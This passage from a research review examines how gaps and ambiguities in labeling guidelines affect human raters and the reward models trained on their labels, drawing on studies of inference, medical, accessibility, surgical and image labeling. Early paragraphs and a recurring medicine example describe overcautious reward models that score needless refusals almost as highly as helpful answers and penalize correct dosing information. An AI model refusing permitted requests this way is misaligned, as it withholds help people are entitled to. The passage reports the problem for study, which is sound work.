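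A gap in the guideline doesn't always do damage. If the developer had wanted B, the same five-rater vote would have increased accuracy from 70% to 84%. Agreement rates don't show which answer the developer wanted, because two raters match on 58% of such items either way. The gap is harder to notice when more raters read the guideline the same way. If 95% of raters had taken the cautious view, any two would agree about 90% of the time, and the item would look easy.

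Even with a clear guideline, a reward model may not learn to penalize needless refusals if its training data has too few comparisons in which they lose, so an overcautious reward model isn't proof of an ambiguous guideline. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* describes a reward model, trained on human data, that scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The paper links this to the difficulty of turning instructions into training data, which has to cover every instruction in balanced proportions.

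### Shared readings in language inference

The hospital-beds example comes from natural language inference, a task in which raters decide whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Jiang and de Marneffe examined 450 pairs of texts with 100 labels each and looked for features that could make raters disagree. In roughly 100 pairs, they found a gap in the guideline. In some, it was unclear whether two phrases referred to the same person or event. In others, the answer depended on when the second text had to be true. In still others, the second text was a question, which can't be true or false.

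Raters sometimes agreed even when the guideline left such a gap. In one example, the first text said that certain people could not restrict the timing of a product's release after it was issued. The second said only that they "cannot restrict timing of the release of the product". The second text follows from the first if it refers to the period after the product is issued, but not if it refers to the period before. The guideline had no rule about time, yet 90 of 100 raters chose "follows".

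Raters seldom converged on one label. At least 80 raters chose the same label on 3 of the 12 pairs with a gap about time, 3 of the 15 with a question, and 11 of the 75 with a gap about reference. Checking where raters disagree would therefore reveal most of the gaps in this sample. But the sample came only from pairs on which exactly three of five earlier raters had agreed. It excluded pairs on which all five had filled a gap in the same way, so the study probably understates how often raters converge.

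Although the 100 raters had passed several rounds of screening and training, 97 accepted the invented report. Only 7 accepted the addition of "all year round" to a sentence about hiring windsurfing equipment, and 32 accepted "American" before "history". Under a strict rule against added information, all three pairs would get the same label. Raters seem instead to have used a shared sense of how much each addition mattered.

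Jiang and de Marneffe attribute these additions to rater behavior rather than to gaps in the guideline. The two causes are hard to separate here, because one sentence in the guideline about added details would have settled all three pairs. The classification also rests on the judgment of two people with linguistic training, who inferred the causes from the texts and labels without asking the raters. Missing context could also explain some cases, since raters saw each pair without the surrounding passage, which might have made clear who or what a phrase referred to.

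In the same dataset, raters tended to choose "follows" when the two texts shared many words, even if the inference didn't strictly hold. Earlier research had found that models trained on such data relied on the same shortcut, and Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that the raters' behavior may be part of the reason. These results should carry over well to raters who check an AI summary against its source, since the judgment is nearly identical. They are less informative about how raters choose between two long answers.

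### A medical sentence without a rule

Experts run into gaps in guidelines too. EU-ADR is a collection of medical abstracts in which experts marked relationships between drugs, genes and diseases. In *Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing*, Li, Good and Su (2015) showed each of 60 EU-ADR sentences about a drug and a disease to ten crowd workers and compared the winning answer with the published label. The two matched on 43 sentences.

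One of the 17 mismatches was over a sentence about children due to have dental surgery. Doctors had traditionally reduced or stopped the children's oral anticoagulant and started heparin, which could result in thromboembolism, a dangerous blood clot. The sentence seems to link the clots to the two changes together, and the guideline had no rule for whether that counted as a relationship between the clots and the anticoagulant alone. The experts chose "false", meaning that the sentence indicated no relationship, while the crowd chose "positive".

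The guideline was clearly ambiguous in this case, but the crowd did not strongly agree on one reading of it. The winning answer got just under 50% of the vote, after the researchers weighted votes by each worker's accuracy on test questions. The final label alone doesn't show how narrow the result was. It also makes little sense to ask whether the experts or the crowd made the error until the guideline's authors decide what the rule should be.

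Other mismatches had different causes. In one sentence, the annotation marked "cyclooxygenase" as a drug, although the drugs were cyclooxygenase-2 inhibitors. Another sentence reported a suspected link between benzodiazepines and birth defects. The experts again labeled the relationship "false", while the crowd called it speculative, which Li, Good and Su consider more accurate. They do not count the mismatches of each type, so the share due to ambiguity is unknown.

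The crowd matched the published label on the 20 sentences where all three experts agreed. All 17 mismatches were among the 40 sentences where only two of the three agreed. Expert disagreement was a useful sign of a problem with an item or its label, but it didn't identify the cause.

### Conflicting principles in preference data

Buyl and colleagues looked for conflicts between criteria in two public datasets of human preferences that developers use to train chatbots, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They used the 21 seed principles of Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project on learning principles from users. These include "be helpful", "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech". For each pair of responses, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which one better followed each principle, or chose neither.

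A pair counted as a conflict if at least two principles favored different responses, and as a consensus if at least one principle favored a response and none favored the other. In the remaining pairs, no principle favored either response. Conflicts made up 15–20% of the pairs. Human raters had chosen the response that no principle favored in 28.9% of the Anthropic consensus pairs and 14.4% of the PKU consensus pairs.

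The 28.9% figure is not an error rate, because Buyl and colleagues applied the principles after the raters had made their choices, and Anthropic had largely let those raters use their own intuitions about harm. A "consensus" could also rest on a single principle if the other 20 were irrelevant to the pair. GPT-4o's judgments are open to dispute too. When asked to choose the better response, Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with the consensus on 9% of the Anthropic pairs and DeepSeek-V3 on 16%.

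The conflicts are more informative about ambiguity. They suggest that if a guideline listed these principles without ranking them, raters would have to set their own priorities on perhaps one pair in six. As Buyl and colleagues point out, making the principles more specific may reduce conflict but leave more pairs that no principle covers.

The study also examined whether reward models learn priorities that nobody wrote down. The researchers inferred from the conflicts how raters had ranked the principles. In the Anthropic data, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty ranked near the top, and being helpful or obedient near the bottom. Two reward models trained on this data ordered only 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the raters, compared with an expected 50% for a random ranking. The raters' ranking may reflect a shared intuition, but it may also reflect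 the focus of this part of the dataset, which was about avoiding harm.

The next step, training language models with these reward models, worked much less well. Afterward, two language models still ordered 71% and 44% of the pairs differently from the raters, about the same as before (69% and 39%). Errors in a reward model may therefore reach the final model less reliably than assumed in the medicine example. But the researchers tested the language models by asking them to choose between responses, and those choices may not reflect what the models would write.

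### What the 18.6% figure measures

Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This is doubtful evidence of the effect a vague word like "harmful" can have, because of how they defined inconsistency. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected in an equally large random set of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the scores varied as much within a theme as across themes.

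However, the prompts within a theme should get different scores. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write versions of each request at 11 levels of harm, from benign to clearly harmful, and selected prompts from across that range. Suppose one rater gives 90 to every privacy prompt, while another gives 10 to a question about which data an app collects and 95 to a request for help tracking a stranger's phone. The second rater may well have the higher ratio but is arguably more careful. The first gives higher scores on average, so raters like these could account for part of the 13-point gap between consistent and inconsistent raters, even if no one was careless.

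The dataset's design also encouraged differences of opinion. Li, Mire and colleagues told raters to use their own values and judgment, and aimed to take 64% of the prompts from the middle three levels of harm. Raters who reported more experience of toxic behavior online gave higher scores, and more educated raters gave lower ones, although personal traits alone explained about 2% of the variation.

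Majority verdicts on borderline prompts flip easily when the pool of raters changes. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and checked whether most of them had scored it above 50. The verdict differed from the full pool's for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 17 prompts are 11% of the dataset's 150, and the two counts together are 18.7%, so the published figure may combine them. Since drawing only from the less consistent raters also flipped verdicts, much of the effect may come from changing who votes on close calls.

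This kind of filter would also miss the misreading in the medicine example, because the 70% of raters who penalize every response that states a child's dose would look perfectly consistent.

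## Do clearer, longer or better illustrated instructions raise accuracy?

In the medicine example, adding the sentence "A correct dose is not harmful if the package also gives it" to the guideline would have been enough, whereas a page on the meaning of harm that never mentioned doses might have made no difference. Three experiments with crowd workers and professional labelers, none of which involved judging a language model's output, help explain why some additions to instructions improve accuracy and others don't.

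### Rules and standards

Legal scholars distinguish between rules and standards. A rule attaches a fixed result to a stated fact, as when a law prohibits driving faster than 55 miles per hour. A standard gives a principle that the decision-maker must apply to the facts. If the law prohibits "excessive" speed, someone has to decide what speed was excessive on that road on that day.

*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024) applies the distinction between standards and rules to labeling. "Mark responses that give financial advice" is a standard, while "Mark any response that recommends buying a named share or fund" is a rule. Most real guidelines fall between the two.

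Rules take more work to write than standards because the writer has to decide cases in advance. Before writing the rule about shares and funds, a developer would need to read a good number of financial responses and decide how to treat pensions, insurance and gold. A standard leaves those decisions to the raters, who have to make them again on every item. Rules are therefore worth the extra work when similar cases come up often, while standards are better when cases are rare and varied. Rules also produce errors when the trigger doesn't match the purpose. For example, the rule about shares and funds would miss a response that tells a user to put all her savings into gold.

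An organization can use both broad standards and specific rules. Laux and colleagues give the example of Facebook, where moderators have to interpret phrases such as "glorifying violence" in the public Community Standards but also follow non-public Implementation Standards for handling particular kinds of graphic images.

### An experiment on wheelchair access

Laux and colleagues recruited 307 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and showed everyone the same 100 photographs of building entrances. Participants marked each entrance as barrier-free or not for a person in a wheelchair. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three sets of instructions, which stayed on the screen during the task:

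- The standard required an entrance to be accessible to wheelchair users without another person's help.
- The incomplete rules required an entrance without steps, but allowed a "small" doorstep or curb where technically necessary. Ramps had to be easy to use and safe.
- The full rules allowed a doorstep or curb of up to 2 cm, and told raters to ask themselves whether the picture showed a stair or a mere doorstep. Ramps also had to have a handrail.

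About half the participants in each group could earn a £3 bonus, on top of £4.50 base pay, if at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen answers were correct.

| Instructions | Approximate length | Accuracy | Raters who said the instructions "helped a lot" | Images that raters had trouble with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15 words | 74.9% | 43% | 18 |
| Incomplete rules | 33 words | 76.8% | 40% | 16 |
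| Full rules | 73 words | 85.6% | 56% | 14 |

Raters with the full rules were 10.7 percentage points more accurate than raters with the standard, a relative gain of 14%, or 43% fewer errors. The incomplete rules added only 1.9 points.

The paper gives other figures for the same effect. In a regression that adjusts for age, education and experience, the coefficient is 0.13 for the full rules and 0.02 each for the incomplete rules and the bonus. Laux and colleagues interpret 0.13 as 13 percentage points. But the regression's constant is 4.27, which suggests that the outcome was the logarithm of percentage accuracy (e^4.27 is about 72). If so, 0.13 is a relative gain of about 14%, which matches the raw averages. The table's caption gives 24 percentage points, but nothing in the table supports that number.

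The bonus had a much smaller effect than the rules. Accuracy was 80.1% with it and 78.2% without it, and the difference was statistically significant only among raters with the full rules, who reached 86.7%. Spending longer on an image was also associated with higher accuracy under the full rules, but not under the other instructions. Both results make sense if effort helps mainly when the instructions contain the answer, since a motivated rater can look carefully for a handrail only if she knows that handrails matter.

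Raters took about 15% longer per image with the full rules than with the standard (2.95 seconds versus 2.56). They also made fewer mistakes with the full rules, so the time per correct label was almost identical, at about 3.4 seconds. With the incomplete rules, raters took about as long per image as with the full rules but were little more accurate than with the standard. Laux and colleagues did not measure the cost of writing any of the instructions.

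As in the medicine example, the errors tended to go in one direction. On entrances that the researchers had labeled barrier-free, raters were 86% to 95% accurate under all six combinations of instructions and pay. On the other entrances, raters given the standard were right only 60% of the time, compared with 76% for raters given the full rules. Without a precise rule, people tended to overlook barriers, and a model trained on their labels could learn to do the same.

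All these accuracy figures are open to a serious objection, because only one of the three groups of raters had seen the criteria that determined their scores. One of the researchers had set the reference labels by applying the full rules, which included a handrail requirement that the other two groups had no way to know about. If a photograph showed a gentle ramp without a handrail, a rater who followed the standard might sensibly conclude that a wheelchair user could get in without help, and the researchers would count her answer as wrong.

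Laux and colleagues reply that raters with the full rules still made mistakes, that the rules came from German building codes, and that differing interpretations of accessibility are undesirable. These points are reasonable. The experiment is good evidence that a rule can get raters to reproduce its author's decisions, which is what a developer wants when raters have the role Coyne calls extension. But it is still much weaker evidence that rules help people judge correctly whether a building is accessible.

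### Surgical images, with and without pictures in the instructions

Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, tested longer instructions on a harder visual task. Their raters outlined the surgical instruments in frames from videos of keyhole surgery. The 864 raters included 156 professionals from four labeling companies and 708 workers from Mechanical Turk. Each rater saw one of three slide decks:

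| Instructions | Slides | Words | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal text | 7 | 168 | Common cases and positive examples |
| Extended text | 10 | 446 | Fuller descriptions, counterexamples and uncommon cases |
| Extended text with pictures | 16 | 961 | The extended text plus annotated pictures, including rare cases |

The study's 14,040 images come from 234 different frames. For each deck, each of the five providers (the four companies and Mechanical Turk) had every frame labeled four times.

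Rädsch and colleagues compared the raters' outlines with high-quality reference outlines from an existing dataset. They scored the match with the Dice similarity coefficient, which is twice the area of overlap divided by the sum of the two outlined areas. It is 1 when two outlines match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap. The researchers counted a score of 0 as a severe error because it meant the rater had missed an instrument completely.

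The extended text did not significantly change the chance of a severe error or the quality of the outlines. The median change in severe errors across the five providers was a 0.4% increase, and changes at individual providers ranged from a 31.7% decrease to a 14.8% increase.

Adding pictures to the extended text reduced the number of severe errors at every provider, by between 13.6% and 52.3%, with a median of 33.9%. In the statistical model, the odds of a severe error with pictures were 0.37 times the odds with minimal text (95% credible interval 0.28 to 0.50). The odds are the probability of an error divided by the probability of no error, so a rater who made severe errors on 30% of frames with minimal text would make them on about 14% with pictures.

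The improvement came mostly on difficult frames, such as those with poor lighting or crossing instruments. Pictures made no significant difference to how well raters outlined instruments they had found. The pictures seem to have helped raters notice and identify instruments more than trace them.

The pictures may not account for all of the improvement, because the deck with pictures also had more than twice as many words as the extended text and covered additional rare cases. The researchers didn't test a 961-word version without pictures, which would have helped separate these explanations.

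The order of the conditions is another weakness. Every provider received the minimal text first, the extended text next and the pictures last, with at least ten days between rounds. Rädsch and colleagues chose this order to keep information from the richer instructions out of the earlier rounds, and they used different raters each time. But anything else that improved by the last round, such as a company's choice of staff for the project, would look like an effect of the pictures. A steady improvement over time is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because accuracy did not increase between the first and second rounds.

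The choice of annotators mattered even more than the instructions. With other factors held constant, a professional's odds of making a severe error were 0.09 times those of a Mechanical Turk worker. This comparison needs some caution because the two groups used different software, and a labeling company supplied the professional annotations and part of the funding. The company's quality checks may also have contributed to the difference.

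### Which additions help?

Laux and colleagues found that longer instructions helped, while Rädsch and colleagues found that longer text on its own did not. These results may be consistent because extra text helps when it lets raters decide cases they would otherwise get wrong. The incomplete rules on wheelchair access were more than twice as long as the standard, but much of the added text was vague, including "small" and "easy to use". The full rules added a height limit and a handrail requirement, which raters could use to decide particular photographs.

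The extended text in the surgical experiment doesn't fit this explanation very well. It covered uncommon cases, such as text displayed over part of the video image, and gave counterexamples. Additions like these should help with difficult items, but they had no measurable effect.

Raters may need to recognize what they are judging as well as know the rules for judging it. Almost anyone can find a handrail from the word alone, but a dark, half-hidden surgical instrument is much harder to identify from a written description, and a picture shows raters what to look for. If this is right, plain text should be enough when raters already know what the words refer to, and pictures or worked examples should help when they don't.

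A simpler possibility is that many raters didn't read or fully understand the extra slides. Rädsch and colleagues note that labeling companies and their clients often don't share a native language, which would make pictures especially useful. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) points out that raters trying to recognize machine-written text can easily skip written instructions. The wheelchair instructions had at most 73 words and stayed visible beside every photograph, so they were harder to ignore than a ten-slide deck.

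Wu and Quinn (2017), in *Confusing the Crowd*, partly tested these explanations. They took seven pieces of popular advice for writing crowdsourcing tasks, such as using bullet points, giving examples and naming the tools workers need. They then wrote eight versions of one task, which asked workers to extract information from a picture. Seven versions each followed one piece of advice and violated the other six, while the control version violated all seven. Fifteen Mechanical Turk workers completed each version.

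None of the seven was significantly more accurate than the control. Naming the tools came closest, with a difference of 30 percentage points, just short of the 32 that the test required. Comparisons among the seven were more revealing. The version that named tools and the version with examples were 50 and 40 points more accurate, respectively, than one that only made the questions independent of each other. Both differences were significant. (Wu and Quinn also report a significant 40-point gap between naming tools and explaining the grounds for rejecting work. Their own table of differences from the control allows a gap of at most 33 points, which would not be significant.)

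Many workers had entered a full web address when the task asked for a shortened one. Naming the tools and giving examples both addressed this mistake. The longest version of the instructions explained why the requester might reject an answer. It had 199 words, compared with an average of about 91 for the others, and its accuracy was within about 3 points of the control's.

These results fit the idea that instructions are useful when they target errors workers make. But Wu and Quinn noticed the connection after seeing the results, and they tested only one task with small groups. Workers could also look at a version and decline it. The share who accepted was 45 percentage points lower for the longest version than for the control, so the people who completed it may have been unusually patient. The gap also shows that long instructions can deter workers on a platform where they choose their own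 tasks.

To target real mistakes, instruction writers have to know what those mistakes are. In a field experiment reported in *Prototype Tasks* (2017), requesters ran a few sample tasks and revised them after feedback from workers. The revised tasks produced better work than the originals.

Asking raters whether instructions are good is less reliable than testing the instructions. Rädsch and colleagues surveyed 298 professional labelers, who named unclear instructions as the main cause of problems in their work. The labelers expected both pictures and fuller text to improve quality, but only pictures did in the experiment. Wu and Quinn also showed workers screenshots of 135 real Mechanical Turk tasks, and the workers rated the instructions 4.1 out of 5 on average. Wu and Quinn suggest that some problems may appear only when people attempt the work, and that requesters with bad instructions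 may already have left the platform.

### When people copy the examples

Examples can also narrow what people produce. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets of language model test questions written by crowd workers. For each dataset, they identified the most common wording pattern among the example questions in the instructions. On average, 72.7% of the examples followed this pattern, as did 60.5% of the questions that workers wrote.

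In one task, workers wrote questions about the duration of events. All three of the task's examples used "how long", and so did 87.6% of the questions in the resulting test set, although workers could have written "for how much time" or "what is the duration of".

This overlap doesn't prove that the examples caused the pattern, since "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. Parmar and colleagues therefore collected questions from ten graduate students, using instructions with and without examples:

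| Task and most common pattern | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of events ("how long") | 68% | 38% |
| Identifying who or what a text refers to ("what is the name") | 32% | 8% |

The examples seem to have had a large effect, even on people who study language technology. But the experiment was small, and the 38% shows that some of the repetition would have happened anyway.

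Giving workers more examples doesn't necessarily stop them from repeating the dominant pattern in those examples. In five of the 14 datasets, workers used the pattern more often than it appeared in the examples, and these datasets had relatively many examples. Parmar and colleagues recommend more varied examples, for instance by showing each worker a different random selection from a large and diverse pool.

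The repetition also made models look better than they were. For six of the datasets, the researchers trained the language model T5 only on questions with the dominant pattern. A smaller version of T5 averaged about 52.6 on test questions with the pattern and 44.0 on those without it. A larger version averaged 54.5 and 50, a gap about half as large.

Most of this probably doesn't carry over directly to judging, because a rater who chooses between two responses writes neither of them and so has no wording to copy. The finding applies more clearly to raters who write something themselves, such as the people who wrote example responses for Llama 2.

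A similar error is possible in judging, however. Suppose that a guideline explains "unhelpful" with four worked examples, and that all four happen to be short responses. Raters might conclude that short responses are unhelpful. Because they would all have studied the same examples, this would be a systematic error. Parmar and colleagues did not test judgments, and the size of any such effect is unknown. A sensible precaution would be to add a short response that is helpful and a long one that isn't. (Ambiguous cases can make useful examples too, but someone has to find and settle them first.)

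### Instructions for judging AI outputs

Few recent experiments have varied the instructions given to people who judge AI outputs and measured the effect on accuracy. Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly covers related questions.

The closest evidence comes from *CQA-Eval* (2025), which examined how to evaluate multi-paragraph answers to clinical questions. It compared coarse and fine-grained instructions for GPT-4o, which graded the answers in place of human raters. The fine-grained instructions did not consistently increase the model's agreement with medical experts. They could help with correctness, but the coarse instructions worked better for relevance, possibly because a grader can check facts one at a time but has to judge relevance from the whole answer. Human raters might respond differently, particularly if longer instructions tire them. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric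 Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) also changes the instructions, including the choice of examples, only for models.

*Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025) measured agreement between human raters who examined people's conversations with a chatbot to see how the users had applied advice on writing prompts. Cohen's kappa was 0.853 for advice with well-defined rules and 0.741 for advice that required interpretation in context. One would expect this if rules leave less room for disagreement, but the raters were also looking for different behavior in the two cases, which may explain some of the difference.

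Two studies describe gaps in real guidelines. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), raters identified opinions about particular features, such as a restaurant's food or service. The researchers assumed that clear instructions had reduced errors, but did not test this, and systematic misinterpretations remained. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) concludes that guidelines for labeling evaluative language must state whether to include implicit evaluations, explicit ones or both. An implicit evaluation such as "The waiter eventually remembered us" criticizes the service without saying that it was bad.

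Röttger and colleagues' hate speech experiment is closer to judging AI outputs than either image experiment, but it measured only agreement between raters. The wheelchair experiment has reference labels but uses photographs. Together, the two experiments make it likely that precise rules would help raters check an AI response for a feature the developer can define, such as a recommendation to buy a specific stock.

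The case for rules is weaker when raters compare two long answers, because no short list of triggers will cover everything the answers might raise. Legal theory favors standards under these conditions. Laux and colleagues add that experts may do better under standards that let them use their knowledge. A doctor comparing two answers about chest pain might notice a danger that the guideline's author never considered, and a strict checklist could stop her from giving it enough weight.

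## How can gaps in a guideline be found and repaired?

Precise rules cover only the cases their writer thought of, which is why the rule about shares and funds missed gold. Guideline writers therefore need ways to find the cases they missed, preferably before raters have labeled thousands of items.

### The traditional revision cycle

Pradhan and colleagues describe the usual approach of organizations with trusted raters, such as the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language datasets for researchers. Raters label a sample of items using the current guideline. They then review the difficult cases and their disagreements, check the relevant parts of the guideline and agree on the answers. The organization adds these decisions to the guideline, and the raters label another sample.

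The cycle has to repeat because a new rule can leave another gap. In the earlier example about medical advice, the added rule was to count any suggestion for relieving a symptom. If a response in the next sample recommends drinking water to prevent headaches, raters must decide for themselves whether to count it, because the rule covers relief but not prevention.

Raters usually notice a gap because they disagree about an item, so this process is likely to miss gaps that nearly everyone fills the same way.

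### Asking raters to search for ambiguous cases

Pradhan and colleagues designed a procedure called FIND-RESOLVE-LABEL to find gaps in a guideline before raters disagree. In the FIND stage, crowd workers see a labeling question such as "Is there a dog in this image?" and search Google Images for pictures that would be hard to label. They give each picture a short tag that names the problem, such as "toy dog". In the RESOLVE stage, the requester, who commissioned the work, marks some of these pictures as "yes" or "no" examples. Software adds the examples to the instructions that raters use in the LABEL stage. The requester can have raters label a small sample first and repeat the earlier stages if the quality is too low.

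Workers found cases that the researchers had not expected. One submitted a picture of a Chihuahua with the tag "toy dog", and the researchers learned that the term covers small breeds as well as children's toys. Another submitted a picture of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognized him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter.

The instructions for the FIND task also had a gap. Some workers submitted pictures that were ambiguous in general rather than ambiguous with respect to the question about dogs, so the researchers clarified the instructions and gave workers an ambiguous example to start from.

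They also tested whether workers did better when they could see what earlier workers had found. Of 15 submissions in each condition, 14 were valid when workers could see earlier finds, compared with 9 when they couldn't. But the researchers judged only 5 submissions useful when workers could see earlier finds, and 4 when they couldn't.

### Did the examples improve accuracy?

To test the LABEL stage, the researchers used 40 images from 11 categories, ranging from real dogs to statues, cartoons and airplanes. They asked three questions about these images and gave each question two possible intended meanings, which made six tasks. For each task, they compared five kinds of instructions, with nine raters per image. Raters from Mechanical Turk labeled the images in sets of 10.

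Pradhan and colleagues report these accuracy figures, in percent:

| Question and intended "yes" answers | No examples | Random examples | Ambiguous examples: pictures | Ambiguous examples: tags | Ambiguous examples: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dog? Dogs, including small breeds | 75.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| 1b. Dog? Dogs and similar animals, such as wolves | 70.1 | 66.4 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 87.0 |
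| 2a. Fake dog? Similar animals | 47.8 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 79.0 | 81.8 |
| 2b. Fake dog? Cartoons, toys, robots, statues, objects | 78.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| 3a. Toy dog? Small breeds | 69.1 | 78.7 | 89.2 | 91.0 | 88.3 |
| 3b. Toy dog? Stuffed toys and robots | 92.9 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 96.9 | 96.6 |
| Average of the six | 72.4 | 78.1 | 85.8 | 89.3 | 88.6 |

Pictures of ambiguous cases led to higher accuracy than random examples on five of the six tasks, although the difference on task 2b was tiny. The largest gain, 23 points, came on task 1b, where the requester wanted raters to count wolves and foxes. Random examples seem not to have helped there, probably because few of them covered the cases that raters got wrong.

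Tags alone did better than pictures alone on all six tasks, and adding pictures to the tags made little difference on average. In the surgical experiment, pictures helped and extra text didn't, but here the words are enough because nearly everyone knows what a robot dog is. A tag also names a whole category, whereas a rater who sees one picture of a robot dog has to guess which of its features matter.

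Raters could sometimes apply a decision to cases that the examples didn't cover. On task 1b, accuracy on stuffed toys rose from 22% with random examples to 100% with tags, although none of the tags mentioned stuffed toys. Raters had seen that robot dogs didn't count and apparently applied the same reasoning. Accuracy on miscellaneous images, such as a hot dog or the word "dog", stayed at about 80%. A requester may not have to resolve every ambiguous case, but she probably needs at least one example of each broad type.

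Wolves and foxes remained difficult on task 1b. Accuracy on these images was 15% with random examples and 74% with tags, but only 48% with tags and pictures together. Some raters may have recognized the wolf and refused to call it a dog. The researchers suggest instead that raters couldn't tell the species apart, but that seems unlikely to be the main reason, because a rater who mistook a wolf for a dog would have given the intended answer.

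The experiment is promising but small. Its percentages for wolves and foxes are consistent with only three images. If so, one rater's answer about one image would change the figure by almost four points. The researchers did no significance tests. They also deliberately included many ambiguous images, some from the FIND stage, so the gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary dataset.

It is also unclear how well the method would work for judging AI responses. Raters can't use an image search to find ambiguous chatbot answers, but a developer could ask them to write some or look for them in past conversations. Short tags might work well for a category such as "advice to prevent an illness" but, like precise rules, would probably help less when raters compare two long answers.

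### When most of nine raters are wrong

Tasks 1b and 2a also show that adding raters can do little to help when a guideline has a gap. With random examples in the instructions, accuracy fell from 98.6% on unambiguous images to 41.7% on ambiguous ones in task 1b, and from 86.8% to 42.2% in task 2a.

The paper's text describes these last two figures as the accuracy of majority votes among nine raters, but the table's heading describes them as that of individual raters. If the heading is right, voting would probably have lowered accuracy, because nine independent raters who are each right 41.7% of the time produce a correct majority only about 30% of the time.

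Checking raters with easy gold items would not have revealed this problem, because raters on task 1b would have passed almost every check while getting most of the ambiguous images wrong.

The raters in task 1b arguably made no mistake, since a wolf isn't a dog and the instructions were simply wrong. That makes the task a weaker example of ambiguity, but the result is still relevant to developers. A developer who asks for "helpful" responses when she means "brief" ones has made a similar mistake, and her raters will give her confident labels for something she didn't want.

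### Sorting gaps from misunderstandings

Low agreement on an item can come from a gap in the guideline, which calls for a new rule, or from a misunderstanding, which calls for better training. In *Sprout*, Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2018) present a tool that asks crowd workers which of these explains the low agreement.

In Sprout, raters first label a sample of items under draft instructions. Sprout then sends the items with low agreement to another group of workers, who each decide whether the instructions allow one correct answer or several. Workers who see several possible answers propose a new rule, while those who see only one write a test question based on the item and explain the answer. The two jobs take about the same effort, so workers have little reason to misreport what they think.

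Sprout treats an item as ambiguous when several workers say it has only one correct answer but disagree on what that answer is. This is sensible because people often don't notice that another reading exists.

Sprout groups similar proposals and shows the requester the largest groups first. The requester then revises the instructions and chooses examples and test questions for training future raters. For instance, a requester collecting pictures of cars could decide whether a ferry carrying cars counts. Sprout does not use the workers' opinions on such cases because only the requester knows what she wants. In *Prototype Tasks*, by contrast, workers left comments on sample tasks.

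Bragg and colleagues tested Sprout with 11 students, who spent up to 18 minutes improving the instructions for each of two tasks. Each student used Sprout for one task and a tool without worker feedback for the other. Most preferred Sprout. Two experts, one of them from the research team, rated the instructions for identifying cars 1.2 points higher on a five-point scale when students had used Sprout. Their ratings did not differ for the other task, identifying travel websites.

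This is weak evidence that Sprout improves instructions. The difference on the car task was not statistically significant (p = 0.11 for each expert). The experts also rated how many kinds of ambiguity the instructions addressed, not whether raters would label more accurately. Bragg and colleagues could not measure accuracy because each student had a different idea of what should count as a car or a travel website.

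Like the traditional cycle, Sprout can miss a gap that all raters fill the same way, unless raters flag the item. FIND-RESOLVE-LABEL can reveal such gaps, but only if someone thinks to search for them. The two methods would complement each other.

### When the requester hasn't decided

Requesters don't always know what they want, even after seeing a difficult case. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) use the term "concept evolution" for how people's idea of a category changes as they label.

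These changes can be large. *better machine learning through data*, a set of talk slides on this research, reports that nine machine learning experts labeled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart, and gave the same label 81.7% of the time on average. For six of the nine, labels moved significantly more often in one direction than in the other, according to a test of symmetry. Careless mistakes should move labels about equally in both directions, so these six had probably changed their standards.

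If one of these experts had supplied the reference labels, a rater who matched her first set perfectly would have scored only about 82% against her second. Some apparent rater error may therefore come from requesters changing their minds.

Kulesza and colleagues proposed structured labeling to deal with this. The requester sorts items into "yes", "no" and "maybe", and can put similar items into named groups within each. If she later decides that toy cars shouldn't count as cars, she can move the whole group at once. She can also look back at the groups to see what she decided about earlier cases. In their experiments, people labeled more consistently with this method than with ordinary labeling.

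Structured labeling takes time, however, because the requester does all the sorting. The Sprout study's tool without worker feedback was a version of this method, and students using it rarely created groups. Some still valued it for making them think about the task themselves. One wanted to start with it so that workers' opinions wouldn't influence her own.

In *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017), crowd workers do the sorting instead. Workers label the items and explain their answers when they disagree. They then read each other's explanations and group the disputed items. The requester can decide how to label these groups after seeing them, so she doesn't need a complete guideline at the start. Chang and colleagues point out that screening raters doesn't fix an incomplete guideline and can lead requesters to reject honest work.

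Revolt is best suited to small datasets, because workers have to explain and categorize every disputed item. Bragg and colleagues consider this too expensive for large ones. They also note that the test of Revolt used simulated requesters, so it didn't show how well real ones would handle the groups. Deciding how to label a group settles only the items in it, so someone still has to turn the decision into a rule if raters will label more data.

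### When to stop, and what to do with old labels

The Sprout process ends when raters no longer seem confused or when the requester decides to stop. New items are a better test of whether confusion remains than the items that prompted the last revision, because the guideline now contains answers to those.

If reviewers find no new gaps in a random sample of 50 items, gaps could still affect up to about 6% of all items, at 95% confidence. If they find none in a sample of 300, the limit is about 1%. These limits hold only if reviewers recognize every gap they see, which is optimistic. A developer might accept gaps in 1% of items if the items are jokes, but not if they are questions about overdoses.

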